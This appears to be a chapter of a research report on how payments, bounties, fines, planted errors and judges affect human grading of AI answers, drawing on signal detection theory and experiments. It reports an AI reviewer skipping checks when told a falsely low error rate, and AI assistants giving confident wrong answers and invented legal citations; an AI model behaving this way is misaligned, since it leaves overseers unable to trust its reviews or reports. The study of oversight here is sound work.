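Suppose a grader earns a bounty B for each genuine error they flag and pays a fine F for each correct answer they flag. Passing an answer earns and costs nothing. If the grader thinks an answer has a chance q of being wrong, flagging it brings in qB − (1 − q)F on average. This is positive when:

q > F/(B + F)

With a $20 bounty and a $2 fine, the grader should flag any answer that has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong. If the bounty and fine are equal, the grader should flag only answers that have more than a 1 in 2 chance of being wrong.

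The value of q depends on the evidence in the answer and on the error rate p, the share of all answers that are wrong. The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the answer were wrong than if it were correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is wrong are p/(1 − p) times this ratio. Flagging pays when those odds exceed F/B, so the grader should flag when the evidence ratio exceeds:

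β = [(1 − p)/p] × (F/B)

When the two bell curves have equal width, the evidence ratio at a distance x above the midpoint between them is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion, where ln is the natural logarithm:

c = ln β / d′

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives a more general formula with separate payoffs for hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes. In that formula, a penalty for each missed error has the same effect on the threshold as an equal increase in the bounty. But an employer can charge the penalty only for misses that someone discovers.

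### What different payments encourage

The experts who judged AI scores in the EduPanel experiment had a d′ of 1.13. For a grader with that d′, an error rate of 10% and an equal bounty and fine, β is 9, so c is the natural log of 9 divided by d′ (2.197/1.13), or 1.94. Wrong answers are centred 0.565 above the midpoint, which puts c 1.38 standard deviations above their centre and gives a hit rate of about 8%. Right answers are centred 0.565 below the midpoint, which puts c 2.51 standard deviations above their centre and gives a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

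| Error rate | Bounty and fine | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 8% | 0.6% | 8 of 100 | 5 of 900 |
| 10% | $20 and $2 | 74% | 32% | 74 of 100 | 287 of 900 |
| 2% | $20 and $2 | 20% | 2.4% | 4 of 20 | 24 of 980 |

When the bounty for catching an error equals the fine for a false alarm, this grader earns the most by flagging only answers that seem more likely wrong than right. Few answers look that bad, so the grader misses 92 of 100 errors. The $20 bounty and $2 fine raise the hit rate to 74%, but about four in five flags are then false alarms.

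If the AI system improves so that only 2% of its answers are wrong, the same payments encourage the grader to catch only 4 of the 20 errors. To restore the previous threshold with a $2 fine, the employer would have to raise the bounty to about $109.

If false flags carry no fine, β is zero and the grader should flag everything, because any flag might earn a payment.

The grader's d′ is 1.13 in every row of the table. Compared with the first payment, the second changed only how much suspicion the grader needed before reporting an error. An employer who counted only the errors caught would think the grader had become about nine times better. Pay can change the criterion immediately, because the grader only has to decide differently. It improves sensitivity only if it leads to more effort or skill, for example by persuading the grader to open the sources or by attracting someone who knows the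 field.

The payments encourage these rates, but graders may not reach them. People usually move their criterion less than the formula recommends, according to *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021).

### Whether reading the answers pays

The best threshold for each answer may still not be the best way to earn money. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the expected value of any threshold, which for this grader is:

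earnings per answer = p × hit rate × B − (1 − p) × false alarm rate × F

At an error rate of 10%, with the $20 bounty and $2 fine, a grader who reads each answer and uses the best threshold earns 92 cents per answer, or about $5.50 an hour at ten minutes each. A grader who flags every answer without reading earns only 20 cents per answer (0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $2), but at five seconds each that comes to $144 an hour.

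The next table shows how the fine changes the value of reading when the bounty is $20 and the error rate is 10%. Someone who doesn't read can flag everything or pass everything, whichever pays more.

| Fine | Earnings per answer with reading | Without reading | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| $2.00 | $0.92 | $0.20 | $0.72 |
| $2.22 | $0.86 | $0.00 | $0.86 |
| $20.00 | $0.06 | $0.00 | $0.06 |

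Reading is worth the most when the fine is $2.22, where flagging an unread answer breaks even on average. If the fine is lower, the grader can profit by flagging answers without reading them. If it is much higher, passing everything is nearly as good as reading, because the grader will rarely be sure enough to flag.

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, prove a similar result for people paid to forecast which of two outcomes will occur. When payments have a minimum and a maximum, a rule gives the strongest incentive to gather information if it leaves an uninformed person indifferent between leaning toward one outcome or the other. They show that this also holds for risk-averse people, although the exact payments change.

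However well the fine is set, a small bounty pays little for the grader's work when errors are rare. Before fines, the expected bounty on an item is p × hit rate × B. With an error rate p of 2%, a hit rate of 50% and a bounty B of $20, that is 20 cents, or $1.20 an hour if each item takes ten minutes. The bounty would have to be $500 for the grader to earn $30 an hour.

A bounty can also reward skimming. At the 2% error rate, the earlier grader who could eventually find 70% of errors, with τ = 10 minutes, would earn about $1.32 an hour by spending 5 minutes on each answer and 73 cents an hour by spending 20. If there are always more answers to grade, the grader earns more by catching the easy errors and moving to the next answer.

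Graders with greater sensitivity can earn more. At a 10% error rate, with the $20 bounty and $2 fine, raising d′ from 1.13 to 2 would increase a grader's best expected earnings by 48 cents per answer. At a 2% error rate, the increase would be 13 cents. Few people would spend ten more minutes on each answer for either amount.

### How much checking is worth its cost

How much checking an employer should want depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Counting the Bandages* models this in minutes of work. It uses the same curve for time and detection as before, but with A = 1, so a checker with unlimited time would find every error. The average time to find an error is τ, the time to repair it is R, and the time lost if it gets through is L.

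At the start, each minute of checking has a chance of about p/τ of finding an error, and each find saves L − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the error rate is above:

p* = τ/(L − R)

Above that rate, the best checking time is τ × ln(p/p*). If τ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and L is 600, then p* is about 0.85%. The checker should spend about 16 minutes on each answer when 20% of answers are wrong and about 4 minutes when 2% are.

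In both cases, 0.85% of answers still go out with an error, because the checker stops when another minute of checking would no longer reduce the total loss, and that happens at the same remaining risk. So a better AI system makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below p*. This depends on the checker knowing the error rate. If more than about 8.5% of answers are wrong and the checker thinks the rate is a tenth of what it is, they save about 12 minutes on each answer, but the extra errors make the total loss 33.5 minutes. A checker who overestimates the rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes.

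*Counting the Bandages* tested this model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the AI reviewer. Each draft gave three financial figures for each of three companies and contained at most one planted wrong figure. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines caught every planted error, and it lost less time than not checking when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

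In 120 reviews where the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine 96% of the time. It made none in about three quarters of the reviews at an error rate of 2%, all nine in 54% at 5%, and all nine in every review at 10% or more. It switched close to the break-even rate, but the model had predicted a gradual increase in lookups.

A partial check would have been slightly better near that rate. When the reviewer could make only one lookup, it caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have, because it chose which line to check. At a 5% error rate, one lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.68 × 600, or 20.4 minutes. The total is 23.4 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and an expected loss of 30 with no check. The reviewer seems to have considered only a full check or no check.

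In another part of the test, 30% of the drafts were wrong but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 cases and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. By the time values in the prompt, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft, but the missed errors lost 135 minutes per draft. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing in 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning.

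The model missed the error only when it never looked up a line that would have exposed it. This is direct evidence that an overly favourable track record can stop one AI model from checking another's work. People may respond differently, because they rarely have the costs written out for them.

People may also weigh errors and effort differently from their employers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally or give it to an AI system and decide how hard to check the result. In its main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the employer and 14 to the worker, and the employer takes only 30% of the worker's effort into account. A worker can therefore check less than the employer would like without being biased or mistaken about the AI. A small difference in the ability to spot the AI's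 errors can also determine whether a worker does the task personally or delegates it with little or no checking.

In principle, a bounty can close this gap, but only if it is about as large as the harm it prevents. Suppose a person does the nine-line check in 27 minutes and values their time at $30 an hour. Ten hours would be worth $300, and a $300 bounty would make a full check worthwhile at error rates above the same 4.5%. A $20 bounty is worth only 40 minutes, so a full check would be worthwhile for the grader only if more than 27/40, or 68%, of the drafts were wrong.

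### Hourly pay, forecasts and planted errors

Hourly pay gives graders no reason to flag blindly or rush, and their wages can be calculated without checking whether each flag is correct. But it doesn't reward them for looking hard. At $30 an hour and ten minutes per answer, if 2% of answers contain an error and graders catch half of them, each error found costs the employer $500. A grader paid only per error found would need the same $500 bounty to earn $30 an hour, so paying per error doesn't make a given standard of checking cheaper.

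The bounty shifts the risk of finding no errors to the grader. In a 40-hour week, the grader would check 240 answers and find 2.4 errors on average, but in about 9% of weeks they would find none and earn nothing. Many people would want more than $500 per error to accept that risk.

Another option is to ask for the chance that an answer is wrong and pay according to a scoring rule, a formula that compares the forecast with the truth. A rule is "proper" if an honest forecast brings the highest expected payment. With the quadratic rule, the payment is:

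100 × [1 − (r − x)²]

Here r is the forecast and x is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Liu and Saona point out that this rule can fail with people who dislike risk. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that the answer is wrong expects 81.25 from an honest forecast, but they can get 75 for certain by saying 50%, and a cautious person may prefer that.

A bigger problem is that a grader can report honestly and be paid well without doing any work. If 2% of answers are wrong, a grader who reads nothing and always reports a 2% chance of error earns 98.04 out of 100 on average. Knowing exactly which answers are wrong would add only 1.96.

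Changing the formula can't solve this. If payments run from $0 to $1, a grader who declares every answer correct without reading it gets the same payment as a perfect grader on the 98% that are correct. Reading can therefore add at most $1 on each of the other 2%, an average of 2 cents per answer. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) notes that some proper rules fail to motivate people to gather information, and gives students who grade assignments as an example. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that averaging separate scores can be far from the best way to motivate effort when people forecast several things at once, which could matter for a long answer with many claims.

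Planting errors in the queue lets a bounty pay regularly even when natural errors are rare. If planted errors make up 10% of the queue, a grader with a 50% hit rate and a $20 bounty earns an average of $1 per answer from them, or $6 an hour at six answers an hour. The employer also has to include answers known to be correct and fine graders for flagging them, because otherwise graders could collect every bounty by flagging everything. False alarms may still increase, as they did when Chen and Howe planted extra targets among images.

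*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler contract, with a basic wage and a bonus for passing a test made up of "golden questions", whose answers the employer already knows, mixed into the normal work. The paper recommends questions that have a clear right answer and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 people who labelled preference data, such questions separated accurate from inaccurate workers better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". This supports using golden questions to measure quality, but doesn't show how much a bonus would improve it.

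The number of planted errors affects how much the bonus depends on luck. Suppose graders have to catch at least 60% of them:

| Planted errors | Chance of the bonus with a 50% hit rate | With a 70% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 85% |
| 50 | 10% | 95% |

With 50 planted errors, a worker who goes from catching 50% of them to catching 70% raises their chance of the bonus by 85 percentage points, compared with 47 points when there are ten. But adding questions reduces the effect of luck more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu and colleagues show that as the test becomes more precise, workers can save effort by aiming closer to the pass mark, where luck still matters.

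### Who decides whether a flag is right

The employer knows where the planted errors are, but a judge has to rule on all the other flags. With the $20 bounty and $2 fine at an error rate of 10%, the judge would have to examine about 361 flags per 1,000 answers to confirm 74 errors. The judge needs to know more than the grader or have better evidence, such as the cited source or a computer-checked proof. Otherwise, the grader earns money by persuading the judge.

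If the judge wrongly upholds a share b of false flags, a grader earns an average of bB − (1 − b)F per false flag. With the $20 bounty and $2 fine, this is positive when b is above 1/11, or about 9%. A grader could then profit by flagging everything, even if every answer were correct.

A judge who misses the same errors as the grader causes the opposite problem. The grader loses no money over those errors, and the employer sees no sign that anything is wrong. If a better grader flags one, the judge may reject the flag and fine them. When the bounty and fine are equal, even a grader who is certain of an error can expect to earn more by passing the answer if the judge is more likely than not to disagree. Over time, graders would learn to report only the errors that the judge can recognise.

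AI judges may miss the same errors as AI graders. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, reports that a second model re-examined 40 judgements and agreed with all of them. The paper doesn't count this as verification, because both models could be making the same mistakes. Even if their errors were independent, 40 agreements would show only that the models disagree on less than about 7% of cases, with 95% confidence.

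Judges can also differ greatly in how strict they are. *One note in three* (2026) examines medical notes written by AI systems. An early panel of three AI reviewers from one model family confirmed 37.3% of suspected errors, while the final set-up, which used two families, confirmed 10.5%. At $20 per confirmed error, a grader who reported 100 suspected errors would have earned about $746 under the first and $210 under the second. The two groups reviewed different collections of notes, which may explain part of the gap. But the paper also cites a comparison on the same notes, where the share flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported.

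Paying graders to agree with one another removes the need for a judge but encourages them to miss the same errors. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) discuss students who grade each other's essays and can agree by glancing at length or formatting, which takes much less work than reading. Gao and colleagues prove that no general payment system based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that honest, careful grading pays best. Graders of AI answers could likewise agree perfectly by passing everything that reads well.

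Gao and colleagues recommend comparing graders with a trusted evaluator on randomly chosen items and paying a flat amount for the rest. They show that this method needs fewer trusted evaluations than a broad class of systems that also reward agreement between graders. The method works less well when errors are rare, because if only 2% of answers are wrong, a grader who passes everything will agree with a perfect evaluator on 98% of them.

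Random checks are still necessary, because a judge who sees only flagged answers never learns what the graders missed. They also provide an estimate of the error rate, which the employer needs to set the fine. By the rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*, if about 67 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the employer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. Whoever checks those answers must be able to recognise the errors the graders overlooked.

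## What experiments and bounty schemes show about paying for accuracy

A formula gives the threshold that earns a grader the most money, but it can't be used to predict whether paying graders makes them check more carefully or whether more careful checking finds more errors. Several experiments have examined these questions by paying people for right answers while an AI system gave them wrong ones.

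### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

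Each person tried seven puzzles. Most could consult an AI assistant based on GPT-4o and were free to ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles and adopted 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

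The participants had to decide whether to accept an AI answer that came with a plausible explanation. They weren't grading, but the experiments are direct evidence about how laypeople check AI output.

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle without the assistant, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with it. The limit may also have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Without it, people who consulted the assistant rejected 25% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. With the limit, they rejected 28% of the wrong answers and 33% of the right ones. However, this change wasn't statistically significant, and some of the apparent rejections may have come from people who ran out of time.

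Shaw and Nave conclude that good AI advice can protect people from the effects of time pressure. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, a time limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% on puzzles where the assistant was right. Among those who used it once or not at all, overall accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. But people chose how often to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When Shaw and Nave combined the data from all three experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy by the same 13.5 points on puzzles without the assistant and on puzzles where it was right.

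### Twenty cents and immediate feedback

In the third experiment, 238 people could earn $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Another 212 people received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
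| Correct when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected more than twice as much of the wrong advice and less of the right advice. If we treat a rejection as a flag, d′ rose from about 0.31 to 1.22, while c fell only from 1.00 to 0.81, so people mainly became better at telling wrong advice from right, rather than more suspicious. This calculation is rough, because the bonus and feedback may also have changed which puzzles people asked about.

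This is the most encouraging result for improving grading with incentives, but the bonus may have contributed little to it. Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback alone could have taught people that the obvious answer was often a trap and that the assistant was unreliable. Someone who gets two puzzles wrong by trusting the assistant has a reason to check the third, even without a bonus. Graders of AI answers seldom get such feedback.

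Much of the improvement was also unrelated to the assistant. Accuracy rose by 22 points on the puzzle without it, more than on the puzzles with it. People seem to have become better at the puzzles in general and therefore better at noticing wrong answers. The assistant still influenced them nearly as much as before. The accuracy gap between puzzles where it was right and puzzles where it was wrong shrank only from 38 points to 35.5. People with the bonus and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they consulted.

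### Film questions with a penalty for wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and a model that nearly always got them wrong. They paid participants but didn't tell them after each question whether they were right. Participants could always decline to answer.

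The first two experiments offered no bonus. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other. When they could ask the AI, the figures fell to 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to gain $0.10 for each correct answer and lose $0.10 for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people with no money at stake and the second is for people who could gain or lose.

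| How people got the advice | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 28%, 33% | 10%, 17% | 1%, 2% |
| On request, with the payments repeated at each question | 28%, 27% | 11%, 16% | 2%, 8% |
| Always on screen | 27%, 27% | 7%, 14% | 1%, 7% |

In the last two experiments, paying for accuracy didn't help people without AI, as one would expect if they either remembered the turtle or didn't. But it helped people who had AI advice, because some of them could have answered correctly on their own and had been accepting the AI's answer instead. The payments recovered only about a third of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI.

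Part of the gain came from people asking the AI less often. When the advice was available on request and the payments appeared only at the start, people with money at stake asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. This should have added no more than about 3 of the 7 points, because half a question is about 8% of the total and people without AI got at most a third of the questions right. The rest presumably came from people who saw the advice and rejected it, which would also explain why accuracy rose when the advice was always on screen. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, so some of the gain may have come from searching the web.

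People with money at stake should have declined to answer far more often. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong answer loses, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. In the first of the paid experiments, people with AI were right on 17% of the questions, wrong on about 81% and declined 2%. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI would have lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

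Participants using AI kept answering because they thought they were right, so a penalty for wrong answers gave them little reason to be cautious. Their average confidence with AI was 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake and 74 when it was, compared with 30 and 38 without AI.

The payments were tiny, and the AI was wrong far more often than one a company would deploy. Larger payments might have worked better, but results from another experiment suggest they often don't.

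### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave reasoning problems to 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer to a randomly chosen problem, and others could earn about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. No AI was involved, so this evidence is indirect.

The larger bonus made students spend 39% longer on each problem. It had much less effect on their answers:

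| Problem | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection puzzles, such as the bat and ball | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract version | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, with counts and a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Testing a rule, abstract version | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule, set in a bar | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the reflection puzzles was statistically significant. Another task measured anchoring by asking students whether a quantity was above or below an obviously random number, then asking them to estimate it. Raising the random number by 10 raised their estimates by about 5, and the larger bonus didn't change this. That is discouraging for graders, who usually see the AI's answer before they form their own.

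The bat-and-ball puzzle differs from the others because people can easily test the tempting answer. Adding a 10-cent ball to a $1.10 bat gives $1.20, not $1.10. In one of the base-rate problems, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. People must work out how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the answer is 8 in 103, or about 8%. Someone who doesn't know how to set up this calculation can think about the problem for a long time without seeing why 80% is wrong.

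Enke and colleagues similarly conclude that hard problems require the right way of looking at them more than effort. Within each bonus level, an extra minute of thinking was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. Researchers and graduate-level students who forecast the results were more optimistic, expecting the larger bonus to raise performance by about 25%.

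The earlier model of time and detection also suggests that pay helps most when a grader could find the error but hasn't tried. A bonus can increase the time t that a grader spends on an answer, but it doesn't directly change A, the share of errors they can recognise. Suppose two graders each spend 10 minutes on an answer, with τ = 10, and a bonus makes both spend 39% longer. If the first can recognise 70% of the errors, detection rises from 44% to 53%. If the second can recognise only 10%, it rises from about 6% to 7.5%.

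The Nairobi results also make it more likely that feedback caused much of the accuracy gain in Shaw and Nave's experiment. In Nairobi, a $130 bonus, worth a month's income, raised accuracy on reflection puzzles by 10 points. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, 20 cents, a lottery ticket and feedback together raised it by 22. The comparison is loose because the participants and some of the puzzles were different, but it seems unlikely that the 20 cents alone raised accuracy more than the $130 did.

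### Rewards for finding rare targets

When people miss errors because they need too much evidence before reporting one, a reward may help even if they learn nothing and try no harder. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) tested this by asking people to find a target in cluttered scenes, varying how often the target appeared, the reward for finding it and the penalty for missing it. People missed more targets when targets were rare, but a larger reward for finding a rare target restored the detection rate. People quickly learned the best strategy, and a model in which they maximised their reward predicted their behaviour well.

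In their 2007 baggage-search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues failed several times to get searchers to adopt a better criterion before succeeding with bursts of frequent targets and feedback.

The positive result applies only partly to grading. A reward that lowers the threshold for reporting an error can help a grader who half-suspects a mistake and would otherwise let it pass, but not one who reads a false citation and suspects nothing. The searchers also knew what their target looked like, whereas graders often have to recognise kinds of error they have never seen.

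### Bounties that attract experts

Most participants in the AI experiments were laypeople, and they were paid for their own correct answers, not for catching the AI's mistakes. No published experiment seems to have paid expert graders for each error they found in AI answers. One of the closest is the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which paying radiologists for accuracy didn't significantly change the results. But the radiologists already read scans to a professional standard, and they were paid for accurate probabilities rather than for catching errors.

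For years, software companies have run bug bounties, which pay experts for each security flaw they report. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. The rewards had barely changed since 2013. Participants reported more high-value bugs after the increase. Some of the additional bugs came from experienced participants who turned to more valuable targets, and some from skilled researchers new to the programme.

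In the model, a bounty can therefore raise A by changing who looks for errors. The experiments with fixed groups of participants couldn't detect this effect because nobody could join when the pay went up. An employer with hard technical answers to check may gain more from attracting a better grader than from motivating the current one.

The evidence is fairly good because Wang and colleagues counted confirmed, distinct vulnerabilities instead of reports. Most reports lead to no confirmed bug, so a count of reports could have risen through spam alone. They also compared the programme with two other Google programmes whose rewards hadn't changed. But Google launched a separate cloud programme in October 2024, which makes the effect of the July increase harder to isolate. Google was also the only large company to raise its rewards in that period, so it may have drawn some researchers away from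 other companies' bugs. If every company raised its bounties together, each would probably gain less. Nobody knows how many flaws remained, so the study can't measure what share of all flaws researchers found.

### When reports cost almost nothing to write

By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, ended their bounty scheme in early 2026 after receiving a large number of poor reports, many written with AI.

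Suppose that a genuine flaw earns $500, a wrong report carries no fine, and an AI system can produce a convincing report for 50 cents. Submitting the report is profitable if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. At that threshold, maintainers have to investigate about a thousand reports to find one real flaw, and a report that reads well takes longer to dismiss than an obviously bad one. These figures are invented, but the payoff formula predicts this incentive when there is no fine.

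Google also receives many reports that lead nowhere, but it has security engineers to sort them, while curl relies on a small team. An employer who pays graders per error would face the same problem if the graders used AI to generate objections. A deposit that the grader loses when a judge rejects the objection would discourage this. With a $20 deposit and the same $500 bounty, a report would need at least about a 4% chance of being right to be worth submitting.

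### Paying people to check published papers

The ERROR project applies the bug bounty model to science. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany launched it in February 2024 to check influential papers, mainly in psychology, for mistakes in code, statistics and citations. Checking papers is closer to grading AI answers than software testing is, because a reviewer often can't prove an error by making a program fail.

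Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) describes a scheme that pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are, up to 2,500 francs. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and providing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

Paying reviewers a fee, plus more for serious errors, avoids some problems of a pure bounty. Reviewers receive the fee even when a paper is sound, so they don't have to invent objections to get paid. The larger payments for serious errors give them a reason to examine the main analysis instead of looking for typos. But they also give reviewers a reason to exaggerate small errors, while the paper's authors gain if an error counts as minor.

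The project planned to publish 100 reviews in four years. The first, in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, found only minor errors, and according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the journal decided that the paper needed no correction. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data. A paid expert review that finds only minor errors may therefore still have missed others.

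The ERROR project had published four reviews by July 2025, according to its co-founder Malte Elson in *The ERROR project* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. It would have published about 30 at its planned pace of one every two weeks. One of the four reviews found a major error that affected a core conclusion of a paper on police use of lethal force (Hehman and colleagues, 2018), and ERROR recommended a correction.

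Four papers, with one major error among them, are far too few to estimate how common such errors are. The sample is also unusual, because the project reviews a paper only if its authors agree. By August 2024, authors had agreed for 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Authors who agree can still find their data and are willing to let a stranger examine it, so their papers may contain fewer errors than most.

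The project also has trouble finding reviewers. Ian Hussey, another of its leaders, told Nature that a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than a paper's authors. Many people with the right skills are doctoral students or postdocs, who could harm their careers by criticising a senior researcher's work. A bonus of 2,500 francs may not make up for that risk. Graders of AI answers aren't criticising a senior colleague, though they may hesitate to overrule a system that their employer has just bought.

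One reader of Gelman's blog worried that authors might plant mistakes and split the bounty with a friend. The organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose reviewers, and that a few thousand francs would be a poor return for damaging a paper that first has to become influential. The risk of gaming the bounty is greater with AI answers if graders choose the questions, because someone paid per error could ask questions they know the model gets wrong. That would help find the model's weaknesses but give a misleading error rate.

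ERROR has no comparison group of unpaid reviewers, so its results can't show whether the bounties improve detection. Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that the project instead aims to estimate how common different errors are and whether finding them is worth the cost, taking into account the cost of further research that builds on a flawed paper.

### Paying reviewers for their time

The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested paying reviewers by offering $250 per review to some of those it invited. Reviewers offered the money were somewhat more likely to accept and returned their reviews about a day sooner, but the journal rated their reviews no higher in quality.

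That is about what one would expect, because the payment rewarded reviewers for delivering a report and had little influence on how closely they read the manuscript. The manuscripts had no planted errors, so the trial can't show whether paid reviewers missed fewer of them. It does suggest that a flat fee can help an employer recruit graders and get work back on time, which matters when qualified people are scarce.

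Such payments remain rare in academic publishing. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026) reports that Jonas Kunst, who founded a publisher four years earlier to pay reviewers and editors, has found it an "uphill battle".

### Lawyers who risk their reputations

Lawyers who submit AI-written documents have much more at stake than a 10-cent penalty. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and newspapers around the world reported their mistake.

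Catching the error required little legal skill, because anyone with access to a legal database could have searched for the cases. If looking up a citation takes five minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, each check costs $25. With a $5,000 fine, checking is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the citation is invented and the court will notice. The damage to the lawyer's reputation strengthens the case for checking.

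A penalty motivates checking only if the person thinks an error is possible. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT told the court that he hadn't known it could invent cases. When he asked it whether one of them was real, the reply was yes. Someone who sees no risk of error expects no penalty, however large the fine. Similarly, the confident people in the film experiments saw no reason to decline.

That excuse became less plausible as the case became famous, but lawyers continued to file invented citations. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case for doing so, reasoning that there wouldn't be so many earlier examples if fines and embarrassment were enough to deter lawyers. By then, most lawyers had probably heard of the problem. Some may have thought it wouldn't happen with their tool or their question, and others may have assumed a colleague had checked.

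These cases show that lawyers sometimes skip even an easy check despite severe penalties. We can't tell from them how well penalties work on average, because courts discover only the lawyers who failed to check, and nobody counts the invented citations that others removed before filing.

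## How well graders estimate the errors they have missed

Before passing an answer, graders have to decide whether to keep checking it, and to decide well they need some idea of how many errors they have missed. A lawyer who suspected that a brief still contained an invented citation, for example, would presumably look up the citations they hadn't checked before filing it.

Graders find it harder to estimate how many errors they have missed than to judge whether a particular verdict is right. A grader who flags a calculation can remember what looked wrong and how sure they were, but has no such memory of an error they didn't notice. Graders also seldom learn about their misses later, because usually nobody rereads the answers they passed. The number of errors they found doesn't help much either, since a low count can result from a good answer or a careless reading.

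### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely a grader's stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that prove correct. Resolution is whether they are more confident in their correct verdicts than in their wrong ones. Suppose two graders reach the same ten verdicts, seven of them correct:

| Verdicts | Correct? | First grader's confidence | Second grader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
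| 1 to 7 | Yes | 70% in each | 95% in each |
| 8 to 10 | No | 70% in each | 85% in each |

The first grader is perfectly calibrated, since they are 70% confident in each of their ten verdicts and get seven right. But their confidence has no resolution, meaning it is no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, so if they had time to recheck three verdicts, they wouldn't know which to choose.

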